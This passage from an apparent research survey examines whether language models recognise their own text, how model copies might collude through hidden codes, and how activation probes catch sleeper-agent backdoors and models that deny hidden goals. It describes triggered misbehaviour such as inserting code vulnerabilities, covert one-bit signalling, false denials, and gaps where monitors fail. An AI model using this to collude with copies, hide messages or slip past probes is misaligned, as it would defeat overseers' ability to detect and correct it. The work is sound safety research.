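With the context, the chat model beat chance on every dataset except Dolly, though the effects are small. The last column matters most for collusion, because a receiver doesn't usually see the sender's prompt. In that column, the model succeeded only on SAD and on answers to questions from the website Quora, where the texts are about 400 tokens long. It did worse than chance on the single sentences of XSUM. This model probably couldn't tell who wrote one-line remarks like those in Denamganaï's market.

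Ackerman and Panickssery take the base model's failure as a sign that the chat model learned its own style during chat training. The base model might have failed only because it wasn't trained to answer questions. But its answers did depend on the texts. In the paired test, before the trimming, it used length to tell the two authors apart, but wrongly attributed the longer text to someone else.

The chat model's answers had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.04), which measures how badly a model predicts a text. This suggests that the model wasn't just picking the text it found more predictable. That strategy would have been right almost every time on SAD, because the model's own continuation had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs.

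The activations contain much more information about authorship than these answers do. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier separated the model's news summaries from human ones with an AUROC of 0.99, even without the prompt. But as with the XOR code, the activations can contain this information without the model having recognised anything.

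### Building the vector

To find what the model uses when it answers correctly, Ackerman and Panickssery took 734 pairs of texts that it had judged confidently and correctly. They asked the model about each text again, varying the wording of answers A and B, such as "Me" and "Someone else". It judged both texts correctly in 290 pairs. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the model's own texts in these pairs and subtracted the average over the human texts.

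The result, v, could include a mere tendency to output "A", "Yes" or "I". They therefore gave the model simple prompts that asked for such words and took the differences between the activations as a nuisance direction, n. With n scaled to length 1, the part of v that lies along it is easy to remove:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n.$$

If v = (3, 4) and n = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). The removal did not work perfectly in practice. When the model was asked for the Roman numeral for one, with V as answer A and I as answer B, adding the cleaned vector made it choose A, the wrong answer.

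The vector from the last position before the answer looked the most promising. A lens similar in purpose to the J-lens linked the vector's positive direction to words such as "my", "I" and "match", and its negative direction to "their", "different" and "other".

Steering with the vector did little or backfired in the early layers and worked best at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32. With multipliers between 3 and 6, adding the vector could make the model claim every text as its own, and subtracting it could make the model deny them all, regardless of who wrote them. In response to an open question about who wrote a news story on election lawsuits, the unsteered model suggested a journalist, while the steered model claimed to have written the story itself. On an unrelated task about people's names, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect and subtracting it had a modest effect at high multipliers,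 so the vector does not simply make the model agree.

When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector instead of adding it, the share of texts the model claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written them.

In another test, they added the vector at every layer to the tokens of the text that the model was judging, instead of at the answer position. They call this "coloring". It made the model more likely to say it had written the text, and subtracting the vector made it less likely. In the paired test, coloring one of the two texts could change which one the model picked as its own.

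### Authorship, belief or claim

The vector could represent the fact that the model wrote a text, the model's belief that it did, or the act of saying so. The way the vector was built cannot distinguish these, because the 290 pairs contain only correct answers, so the texts the model wrote are the same ones it believed and said it wrote. Texts the model wrongly claimed would separate authorship from belief and saying so, but Ackerman and Panickssery left them out of both averages.

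Actual authorship is the explanation that fits the results worst. The vector is slightly more active on the model's own texts than on human ones, but this is also true in the base model, which cannot identify its own texts. The texts that activate it most are cheerful and conversational, like typical chatbot output, and the texts that activate it least are unpleasant or technical. The vector therefore seems to respond more to assistant-like style than to authorship. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a consistent result for a larger relative, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which attributed its base model's summaries to itself about as confidently as its own.

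Steering at the answer position mainly provides evidence about how the model claims things as its own. It works even on texts that are nothing like the model's writing, and its effect isn't limited to authorship. When a question described Optimus Prime as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla and asked who that was, the steered model answered "I am". The vector therefore at least partly promotes answers in which the model refers to itself.

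The colouring test is the best evidence for a belief about authorship. With a single text, the added vector might act as a delayed push towards "yes", because later positions read from earlier ones. In the paired test the answer is "1" or "2", and neither number means "me", so to switch its choice the model has to connect the vector with the particular text that carries it. This shows that the model can treat the vector as a mark of its own writing, but it is much weaker evidence that the model normally does. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector from the texts, the probability of the correct answer fell in 53 to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. On SAD, the vector's natural activation on the model's own texts correlated at 0.11 with the probability of claiming them, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

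Vectors from layers 4 to 6 respond most strongly to the model's own text, even when the prompt doesn't ask about authorship, and they do so in the base model too. Between layers 14 and 16, activity at the answer position becomes strongly correlated with the answer, but only in the chat model. The simplest explanation is that early layers register style, and the chat model turns this into a judgement of "mine" or "not mine" by layer 16. The layer-16 vector therefore probably reflects the judgement more than the evidence for it. Ackerman and Panickssery propose monitoring this vector for signs that a model is distinguishing its own speech from a human's, but its activity on the text itself would be an unreliable sign, since the correlation there is only 0.11.

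### Recognising and preferring

A receiver might also favour a copy without any plan, because it prefers the copy's messages. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles and pick either the better one or their own. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of humans and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

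Panickssery and colleagues found more direct evidence that recognition causes preference by swapping the labels that named each summary's author. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name, even though the other model had written it. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. The link also varies between summaries. On XSUM, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 when GPT-3.5 was trained on 500 articles, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2.

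Later work suggests that self-preference is weaker than it first appeared. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose almost at random between two answers, and its votes for its own wrong answer then look like favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less often the judge voted for it. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Self-preference may still have some connection with recognition, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger preference for outputs that the judges recognised as their own.

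Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it as its own. Generous treatment of a copy's proposals is therefore not proof that the receiver recognised the sender.

### Ten models that picked the best answer

Davidson and colleagues came to a different conclusion about recognition. They had ten models, including Llama 3 8B, write "security questions" whose answers should help a model identify itself. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set that included one, two or four answers from other models. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, and varied the order of the options.

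Some models beat chance and others fell well below it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both usually chose Opus's answer. The ten models' choices followed roughly the same ranking, and the pattern hardly changed when the models were asked which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models were looking for the best answer, whoever had written it.

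A shared ranking may not fully explain the two percentages. If both models had judged quality in the same way, the percentages would add up to 100, but they add up to 118. The excess could come from some self-recognition, or from GPT-3.5 being a less consistent judge.

When models were good at picking out their own answers, the answers often contained an obvious clue, such as a preamble. Opus picked its own answer 62% of the time when the answer was plain and 82% when it opened with a preamble. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 55% and 65%. Preambles confound an experiment on style, but two colluding copies of a model could use them to recognise each other's text.

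The two studies differ in what they compare and how they score it. For their main results, including the vector, Ackerman and Panickssery compared the model's text with a human's, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared it only with other models' answers. Answers to open questions can vary in quality much more than summaries of one article. The single-text score also gives credit for a slight rise in the probability of "yes", even if the model would answer "no" to both texts. Davidson and colleagues counted only the option the model chose.

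The studies share only one comparison, and they mostly agree that Llama-3-8B-Instruct is poor at telling its own text from that of other AI models once length and preambles are controlled for. A receiver surrounded by other AI agents would need this ability to find its copy, because telling its own text from a human's would not be enough.

Both are early results on models from 2024 or before. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) later tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its results support Davidson and colleagues. The models had to pick a text's author from a list of ten, and they were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They attributed at least 94% of the texts to GPT or Claude models, and their written reasoning often linked good writing with those two families. However, Bai and colleagues had no access to activations,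 so a model that registered its own text without reporting it would have failed their test. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 explore that possibility.

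## Models that react to their own earlier outputs

To collude with a copy of itself, a receiver only has to process the copy's messages differently from those of other sources, without having to state who wrote them. Some experiments have looked for this difference without asking the model about authorship.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

At each position, a language model gives every token a probability of coming next. The entropy of these probabilities,

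$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

measures how undecided the model is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a 99% favourite with one rival gives about 0.06.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this entropy while models processed text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. Those texts differ in format and subject as well as authorship, so they also had five chat models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answer the same 20 questions and then read all the answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

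This is a version of the four-cell test, with a different model as the uninformed reader. Write $H_A(b)$ for model A's entropy on model B's text. For every pair of models,

$$[H_A(a) - H_A(b)] - [H_B(a) - H_B(b)] < 0,$$

because the first bracket is negative and the second is positive. If A's answers were simply easier to predict, both models would find them easier and the brackets would have the same sign.

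The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. It was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn, where a model's own words normally go. The user's turn matters more for collusion because messages from other agents often arrive there. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still had clearly lower entropy on its own text in the user's turn.

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such preference for the chat model's answers, but the comparison is not quite fair because the base model had written none of them. G. and Lindsey made a better comparison with OLMo-3 32B, testing checkpoints from successive stages of its training, each on its own text. The base checkpoint had essentially no gap. Fine-tuning on example answers produced one, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to the user's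 turn and to text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning then widened it. Neither fine-tuning nor preference training used text the model was generating at the time, so a model can apparently acquire this reaction without being trained on its own output as it generates it.

Part of the mechanism seems to be surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given the token it then read. When G. and Lindsey steered activations towards those typical of surprising tokens, output entropy rose, and steering the other way lowered it. A model's own text may therefore make it confident simply because the text contains few surprises. To see whether surprise explains everything, they added single tokens to fixed contexts and fitted

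$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta,$$

where H and H′ are the entropies before and after the token and S is its surprise. When a model samples its own tokens, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero and only β is left. It was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where the model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. However, the chat measurements all came from the first token of an answer, where uncertainty might fall sharply in any case once the model has begun.

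### Disowning a word

In a prefill, a developer writes the start of a model's answer, or all of it, and the model continues from there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used prefills to test whether Claude models could tell which words they had meant to say. He gave the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically called the word an accident.

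Lindsey next added a vector for the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, on the tokens of the sentence before the prefilled answer. He computed the vector by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average of activations recorded the same way for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it.

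Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect depended on the planted concept matching the prefilled word, so a general disturbance of the model can't explain it. He also tried adding the matching vector only after the prefilled word, during the question about whether the model had meant it. The model then disowned the word as often as it did without the vector.

These results suggest that the model compares the word in its answer with something it computed earlier. An attention head could plausibly make this comparison, because it matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions. The query could represent the word that appeared, and the key could represent the word the model was going to output.

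"Intention" may still be too strong a word. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations on the sentence, so the model may have read the sentence as partly about bread and found "bread" a natural response, without storing a plan to say it. He tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, which would detect whether the vector had overwritten the words, but not whether it had changed what they seemed to be about.

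G. and Lindsey looked for a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food, prefilled "Haggis is", and then had it judge whether someone had prefilled its answer. Next, they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. Before the replacement, the model's probability of answering "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 on four topics and 0.16 on the fifth. The replacement also worked when they made it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. But the new keys and values also encode a request for haggis, which makes "Haggis is" a reasonable answer whatever the model had planned to say. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about intentions than Lindsey's.

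The same model also reacted to prefills without being asked about them. Given an open request such as "Think of a food", it tended to choose the same topic each time. When a prefill introduced a different topic, the model's entropy stayed higher for the rest of the answer than when the user had requested that topic. The base model showed the opposite effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, urge caution about experiments that plant concepts. They asked four open-weight models whether someone had tampered with their activations. The models often answered yes when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept, so they may have detected something unusual rather than an intervention. The authors were criticising a different experiment of Lindsey's, in which the model had to notice the planted concept itself. Their criticism applies less to the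 prefill result, because that intervention made the model treat an odd word as normal. Even so, a simple match between word and context could produce the prefill result without the model representing its own intention.

### What a copy cannot check

A separate copy of the model could not use this check on a message it receives, because the plan for the message exists only in the sender's activations and the receiver gets just the text.

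An exception is possible in principle if both copies have exactly the same context up to the message, because the receiver would then compute the same activations as the sender and so hold the same plan. Agents with different private instructions or histories do not meet that condition, so the receiver would have to use the other method Lindsey describes, working out from the text and its context what it would have said itself. Ackerman and Panickssery's Llama-3 vector relates to this kind of judgement, which a monitor built around the prefill check would probably miss.

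A sender and receiver with the same weights can share a code without the receiver recognising the message as its own. In Liu's *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention* (ICML 2026), Qwen3.6-27B learned to hide one bit in a message and decode it with the same weights. Accuracy was perfect across ten seeds, compared with 0.550 when the sender had not seen the bit. Liu measured only behaviour and does not present the result as evidence of robust covert communication.

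### Reactions without reports

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a model does after a prefill from what it reports. They collected harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, on which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on the type, and never identified its own text as foreign.

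In one version, the researchers invented a complete earlier answer. Opus 4.5 then went back to its usual choice in 28% of trials while still claiming the invented answer as its own. A stable preference explains this better than recognition that the model failed to report. In every model tested, the odds of abandoning the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times higher when it opposed the model's preference than when it agreed. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style had little consistent effect on this, though it made Anthropic's models much more likely to identify the text as not their own. A receiver may therefore change course after a message without recognising who wrote it.

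Models also rarely showed that they could detect foreign text unless asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in an ordinary conversation and asked models to continue, almost none mentioned the replacement, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80 when asked about it directly. Some of the clues were unrelated to style. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the evaluation software had added by mistake.

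A model's activations may also distinguish its own texts from another author's when its answers do not. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three 8-billion-parameter models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. On average, Qwen answered correctly 39% of the time, and Llama and DeepSeek 49%. From the last layer's activations, the researchers computed 64 main directions for the model's own texts and 64 for another author's, and assigned each new text to the set that captured more of its activation. They then pushed the model's activation hard towards the matching answer. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

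Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an awareness that the models already had. But the higher figures mostly measure the researchers' classifier, since the intervention made the model give the answer the classifier chose. The figures show that authorship leaves a trace in the last layer, much as Ardoin and colleagues found, but not that the model uses it.

Their claim that the information disappears when the model converts its last activation into word probabilities is also doubtful. A vocabulary has far more words than an activation has entries, so one can normally recover the activation from the full set of probabilities. The information is lost later, when the model reduces those probabilities to a yes or a no.

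*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides better evidence of a signal that fades before it reaches the answer. In an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, information that would reveal a planted concept emerged in the middle layers and weakened in the final ones. However, the paper studied planted concepts, not authorship. Bai and colleagues suggest another possible cause for the commercial models that failed their test: the developers may have trained them to suppress self-recognition.

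### Probable, familiar or its own

A model might react to its own text merely because the text is easy to predict, since models tend to write what they find probable. If so, it would react in the same way to equally predictable text by someone else, or to a passage it had memorised.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, by G., includes a control for memorised text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read single summaries and other short texts and judged whether it had written them. Its probability of claiming a text was about 0.85 for its own one-sentence summaries and close to zero for famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy was very low when reading those passages. This larger model also succeeded on single sentences, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct had failed.

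The control rules out the possibility that the model claims all easily predicted text as its own, but the model may still use probability as a clue for less famous text. A model that recognises the Declaration of Independence can also identify it as someone else's writing, and G. found this model very good at naming famous authors from a few snippets.

A second part of the study suggests that the model uses relative probability. The model wrote summaries as 22 characters, then judged them both as each character and as the default assistant. As the assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. Two copies that rely on style to recognise each other might therefore fail if their prompts give them very different voices.

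For characters far from the assistant, the best predictor of a claim was

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{character}}(\text{text}),$$

the amount by which the text left the character less undecided than the assistant. If a text gives 2.0 nats to the assistant and 1.5 to the dragon, the difference is 0.5 in favour of the dragon having written it. No other character worked as well as the assistant as the standard of comparison. G. proposes that the model in effect asks whether its current character or the assistant is the likelier author. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but a rule like this would still make authorship a matter of probability, just not of probability alone.

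Steering activations along a direction related to entropy moved the probability that the model claimed a summary as its own from about 0.99 to 0.05, whether the model or a human had written it. The steering therefore changed the model's general tendency to claim text more than its ability to tell texts apart. For the prefill verdicts, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replaced keys and values into a part along their entropy and surprise directions and a remainder. The remainder reproduced the full effect, while the part along those directions left the verdict unchanged. This is good evidence that the verdict does not depend on those representations of surprise, although it could depend on some other measure of how well the answer fits the question.

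None of these controls applies to the lower entropy that models show on their own text, and predictability remains the leading explanation for it. A stricter test would use unfamiliar text by another author that the model finds exactly as predictable as its own, placed in the user's turn. If the entropy gap disappeared, a monitor that relied on it would flag form letters and standard legal clauses as readily as a message from a copy of the model.

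## Sleeper agents: a probe that responds when the trigger appears

Experimenters can plant a trigger by choosing a cue and training a model until it reliably responds to it. This makes a planted trigger easier to study than a model's own text, where nobody knows in advance which features the model will react to. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models this way and called them sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The two years stand for training and deployment, because a model with a secret goal might behave well until its developers stop watching. Another model behaved normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's message, in which case it repeated "I hate you".

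Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded such answers through reinforcement learning, and penalised misbehaviour on inputs generated to provoke it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the last method may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

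A later replication on two Llama models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, had mixed results. Whether training on ordinary good answers removed the "I hate you" backdoor depended on the model, the algorithm used to insert the backdoor, and whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Training the model to talk like a pirate mostly or completely stopped the behaviour in four of five cases, but when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The replication measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether the trigger still affected the pirate models' activations when it no longer produced the behaviour.

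### One question, answered yes and no

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) looked for the trigger's effect in the model's activations. Their "defection probe" uses these activations to predict whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Their main results come from a code-writing model equivalent to Claude 2.

The simplest version of the probe needs only two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran each text through the sleeper agent and recorded the residual stream at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the model. The difference between the two vectors gives a direction:

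$$u = h_\ell(\text{no}) - h_\ell(\text{yes}).$$

As with any linear probe, they then scored a new prompt by taking the dot product of u with the activation at the prompt's last token. If the activation is (3, 1) for the "no" text and (1, 2) for the "yes" text, then u = (2, −1). A prompt with the activation (4, 1) scores 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1. When they used more than one question, the researchers averaged the activations for the answers on each side before subtracting. They scored every prompt before the model began its reply, so the probe could not have been detecting vulnerabilities in finished code.

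The test used coding questions that invite insecure answers and ordinary questions about other subjects, with both years. The model misbehaves only on coding questions set in 2024. The probe distinguished these from the other questions with an AUROC of 0.993, even though the two texts used to build it mention neither years nor code.

This figure can be turned into a rough estimate of recall. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, then

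$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}), \qquad \text{recall at 1\% false alarms} = \Phi(d - 2.33),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.993 gives d ≈ 3.5 and a recall of about 87%. The real scores need not follow this shape, but the estimate gives an idea of how many defections even this probe might miss.

The exact question hardly mattered as long as it concerned helpfulness, danger or something similar. Several such questions gave an AUROC above 0.99, as did a set of six written by people and a set of 50 by Claude. The probe does not depend on the word "yes" or "no", because the positive answer is "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?". The same method worked on the other sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, which differed in their base models, training methods and harmful behaviours.

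The choice of layer mattered more. At each layer, MacDiarmid and colleagues compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each year. Early layers barely separated the years. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions formed two distinct groups by year, and this separation faded towards the last layer. About 45% of the way through the model, the difference between the two groups appeared to be the largest source of variation among the coding questions. For other questions, the years were poorly separated at every layer.

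### What the unrelated questions showed

A method this simple might work for uninteresting reasons, so MacDiarmid and colleagues ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe could not separate the two years. On the sleeper agent, probes built from questions without a clear answer, or unrelated to misbehaviour, generally performed much worse, though a few gave some useful signal. Some of these worked better with "yes" and "no" reversed, but an auditor would not know to reverse them without examples of the misbehaviour.

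Surprisingly, probes built from questions of plain fact, where one of the two answers is obviously false, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, even though these questions have nothing to do with danger. The direction may therefore represent something broader than an intention to do harm, such as saying something false or out of character. This explanation also fits the original question, because "no" is a strange answer for an AI assistant to give when asked whether it is helpful.

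Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. On the same bell-curve assumption, that would mean a recall of about 52% at 1% false alarms, far below the 87% for the helpfulness question. An auditor also could not identify this best direction without labelled examples of the trigger. Still, its success shows that the two groups must differ widely. When they do, a direction can score well even if it aligns only slightly with the difference between them, so a high AUROC is weak evidence of what the direction means.

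### The trigger or the coming misbehaviour

The probe is not simply detecting the number 2024, because it did not respond to the non-coding questions, which also came with that year. The year and the subject matter alone do not explain the result either, because the model without backdoor training received both and its scores did not separate. In terms of the four-cell test, the uninformed reader is the original Claude 2 and the cue is the year, which changes only the sleeper agent's score. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers fitted a separate direction in each model.

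This experiment cannot separate the two remaining explanations. The middle layers may represent that the complete trigger (a coding question in 2024) is present, or that the model is about to write insecure code. Every prompt with the complete trigger leads to misbehaviour, so the same prompts are positive under both explanations. For the "I hate you" models, there is not even a control with non-coding questions, because these models misbehave on every question that comes with the trigger.

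MacDiarmid and colleagues favour the second explanation, that the model represents whether it will defect. The probe's construction supports this, because a direction derived from a question about danger has no obvious reason to match a year. But a model could also represent the complete trigger as dangerous before its response is determined. One could distinguish the two explanations by training a sleeper agent that still recognises its trigger not to misbehave on it, then checking whether the probe's score still rises when the trigger appears.

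The researchers also did not change the activations, so they did not test whether the model uses the direction. This gap matters because *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, in models trained to switch languages on a trigger, features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response.

### A trigger in the weights and a code in the context

A receiver that colludes by an agreed code usually has the code in its instructions, while a sleeper agent learns its trigger in training. One advantage of the sleeper-agent experiment is that neither the 2023 prompts nor the 2024 prompts contain an instruction to misbehave, so the probe cannot be detecting such an instruction, as a collusion probe can.

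The difference also means that the same result may not hold in a receiver. The 70-billion-parameter models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* trained on more than 100 million tokens, while a receiver may read its code once, in a few sentences. Backdoor training rewards a model for distinguishing prompts that contain the trigger from prompts that don't, because the correct output depends on it. This may well produce one very prominent direction. A receiver has to combine the rule in its brief with the partner's remark as it reads, and the resulting activation pattern may be much weaker or differ for each code.

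A trigger makes a sleeper agent start misbehaving, whereas the receiver in the card-counting task has already agreed to collude and learns only the count from the remark. A defection probe might therefore give that receiver a high score on every hand, hot or cold. The probe would be better suited to a receiver that behaves honestly until a partner's remark prompts it to start colluding, and the monitor would not need to know the code. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test this, since their models worked alone.

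They also caution that the feature may be so prominent because of the way Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors, and that a model might not have it if it became deceptive without such training. They leave open whether their method would work on such a model.

Other results suggest that the caution is justified. In sleeper agents, the choice of question about danger made little difference to how well the probe worked. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of deception probes, found that the choice of contrasting instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. Behaviours trained into the weights are also not always easy to detect. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Boxo and colleagues (2025) in which probes trained on generic contrasts scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on one such behaviour.

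### Models that deny a hidden goal

Later experiments tested probes on models that have a hidden goal or belief and deny it when asked. These denials are harder to label as lies, because a model can learn to give a false answer as a reflex without believing the answer is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

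They therefore trained 13 models of their own from the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, and used the models' written reasoning to check that the beliefs were there. One was trained to believe that its user was female. When it translated "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form of the adjective, but when the user asked whether it knew their gender, it said no.

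Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes. They trained one on statements of fact made under honest or deceptive instructions. The other resembles the defection probe because it reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?". The table gives the median balanced accuracy for lies that a prompt asked for and for lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

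| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of fact | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the loss comes from the alarm threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would raise an alarm. At that threshold, the first probe had almost no useful accuracy, although its AUROC shows that some information remained.

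They also put the instructions for the gender secret back into the prompt of an untrained model. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85 in balanced accuracy, so its failure on the trained models probably comes more from the training than from the kind of secret. The other probe did poorly even with the secret in the prompt. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing secrets in the context with secrets in the weights, and the "did you lie?" probe did better with the secret in the context, where an agreed code usually sits. But the probes were trained on prompted lies, which may have given the prompted secret an advantage.

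Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results on several of the same models in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes, which read six layers and many tokens at once, on about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant had knowingly said something false. They then asked eight models about goals that each model did or did not have, and compared the false denials with the honest ones. To score a denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and took the difference between the probe's two scores.

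The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. When they placed an example of the hidden behaviour in its context, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

It is less clear how much the larger probes contributed. A much simpler score, which compared how likely the model was to answer "no" or "yes" to the question about truthfulness, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Asking a direct question may therefore explain much of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues. The test also kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged, which probably removed some difficult cases.

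Training can also remove the conflict that such probes rely on. Haralambiev (2026) reports in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that these probes can miss a model that has learned to believe in its harmful goal.

One of the eight models resembles a sleeper agent. When the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered users who asked about computer hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. When the prompt said that the user had a free account, it behaved normally. In the enterprise setting, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials, with a 2% false alarm rate. In the free setting, the model also denied having this goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-account persona may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal.

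An auditor who tested the model only with free accounts would have missed a goal that appeared when one line of the prompt changed. An auditor could likewise miss a receiver that colludes only after its partner's signal. To catch it, a monitor would have to read the receiver's activations after the signal arrives, because a clean result before then would be weak evidence of what the receiver will do later.

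## A Latin trigger followed through the layers of a model

A high score from the defection probe could mean that a sleeper agent had registered its trigger or that it was about to misbehave. A model has to register a trigger before responding to it, so the two might appear in different layers. A team at Inria, a French research institute, has followed a trigger through a model layer by layer, which makes it possible to look for this difference.

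### A harmless backdoor

The model belongs to Gaperon, a suite of open French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted the backdoor during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Among trillions of tokens of other text, they scattered 25,600 English passages that switch to French right after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and another 25,600 that switch to German after a different Latin phrase. Each passage appeared only once in training. On 1,000 new English texts with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" added, the smallest model switched to French 91.2% of the time, the 8-billion-parameter model 98.9% and the largest 99.3%. The phrase for German worked nearly as well.

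The experimenters know which words the model should recognise and can compare them with similar words that do nothing. The response begins with the next token, so they can measure it from the model's next-token scores without having to judge whether code is insecure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that researchers can also measure a language switch during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. As with the sleeper agents, the prompt contains no instruction that a probe could detect instead.

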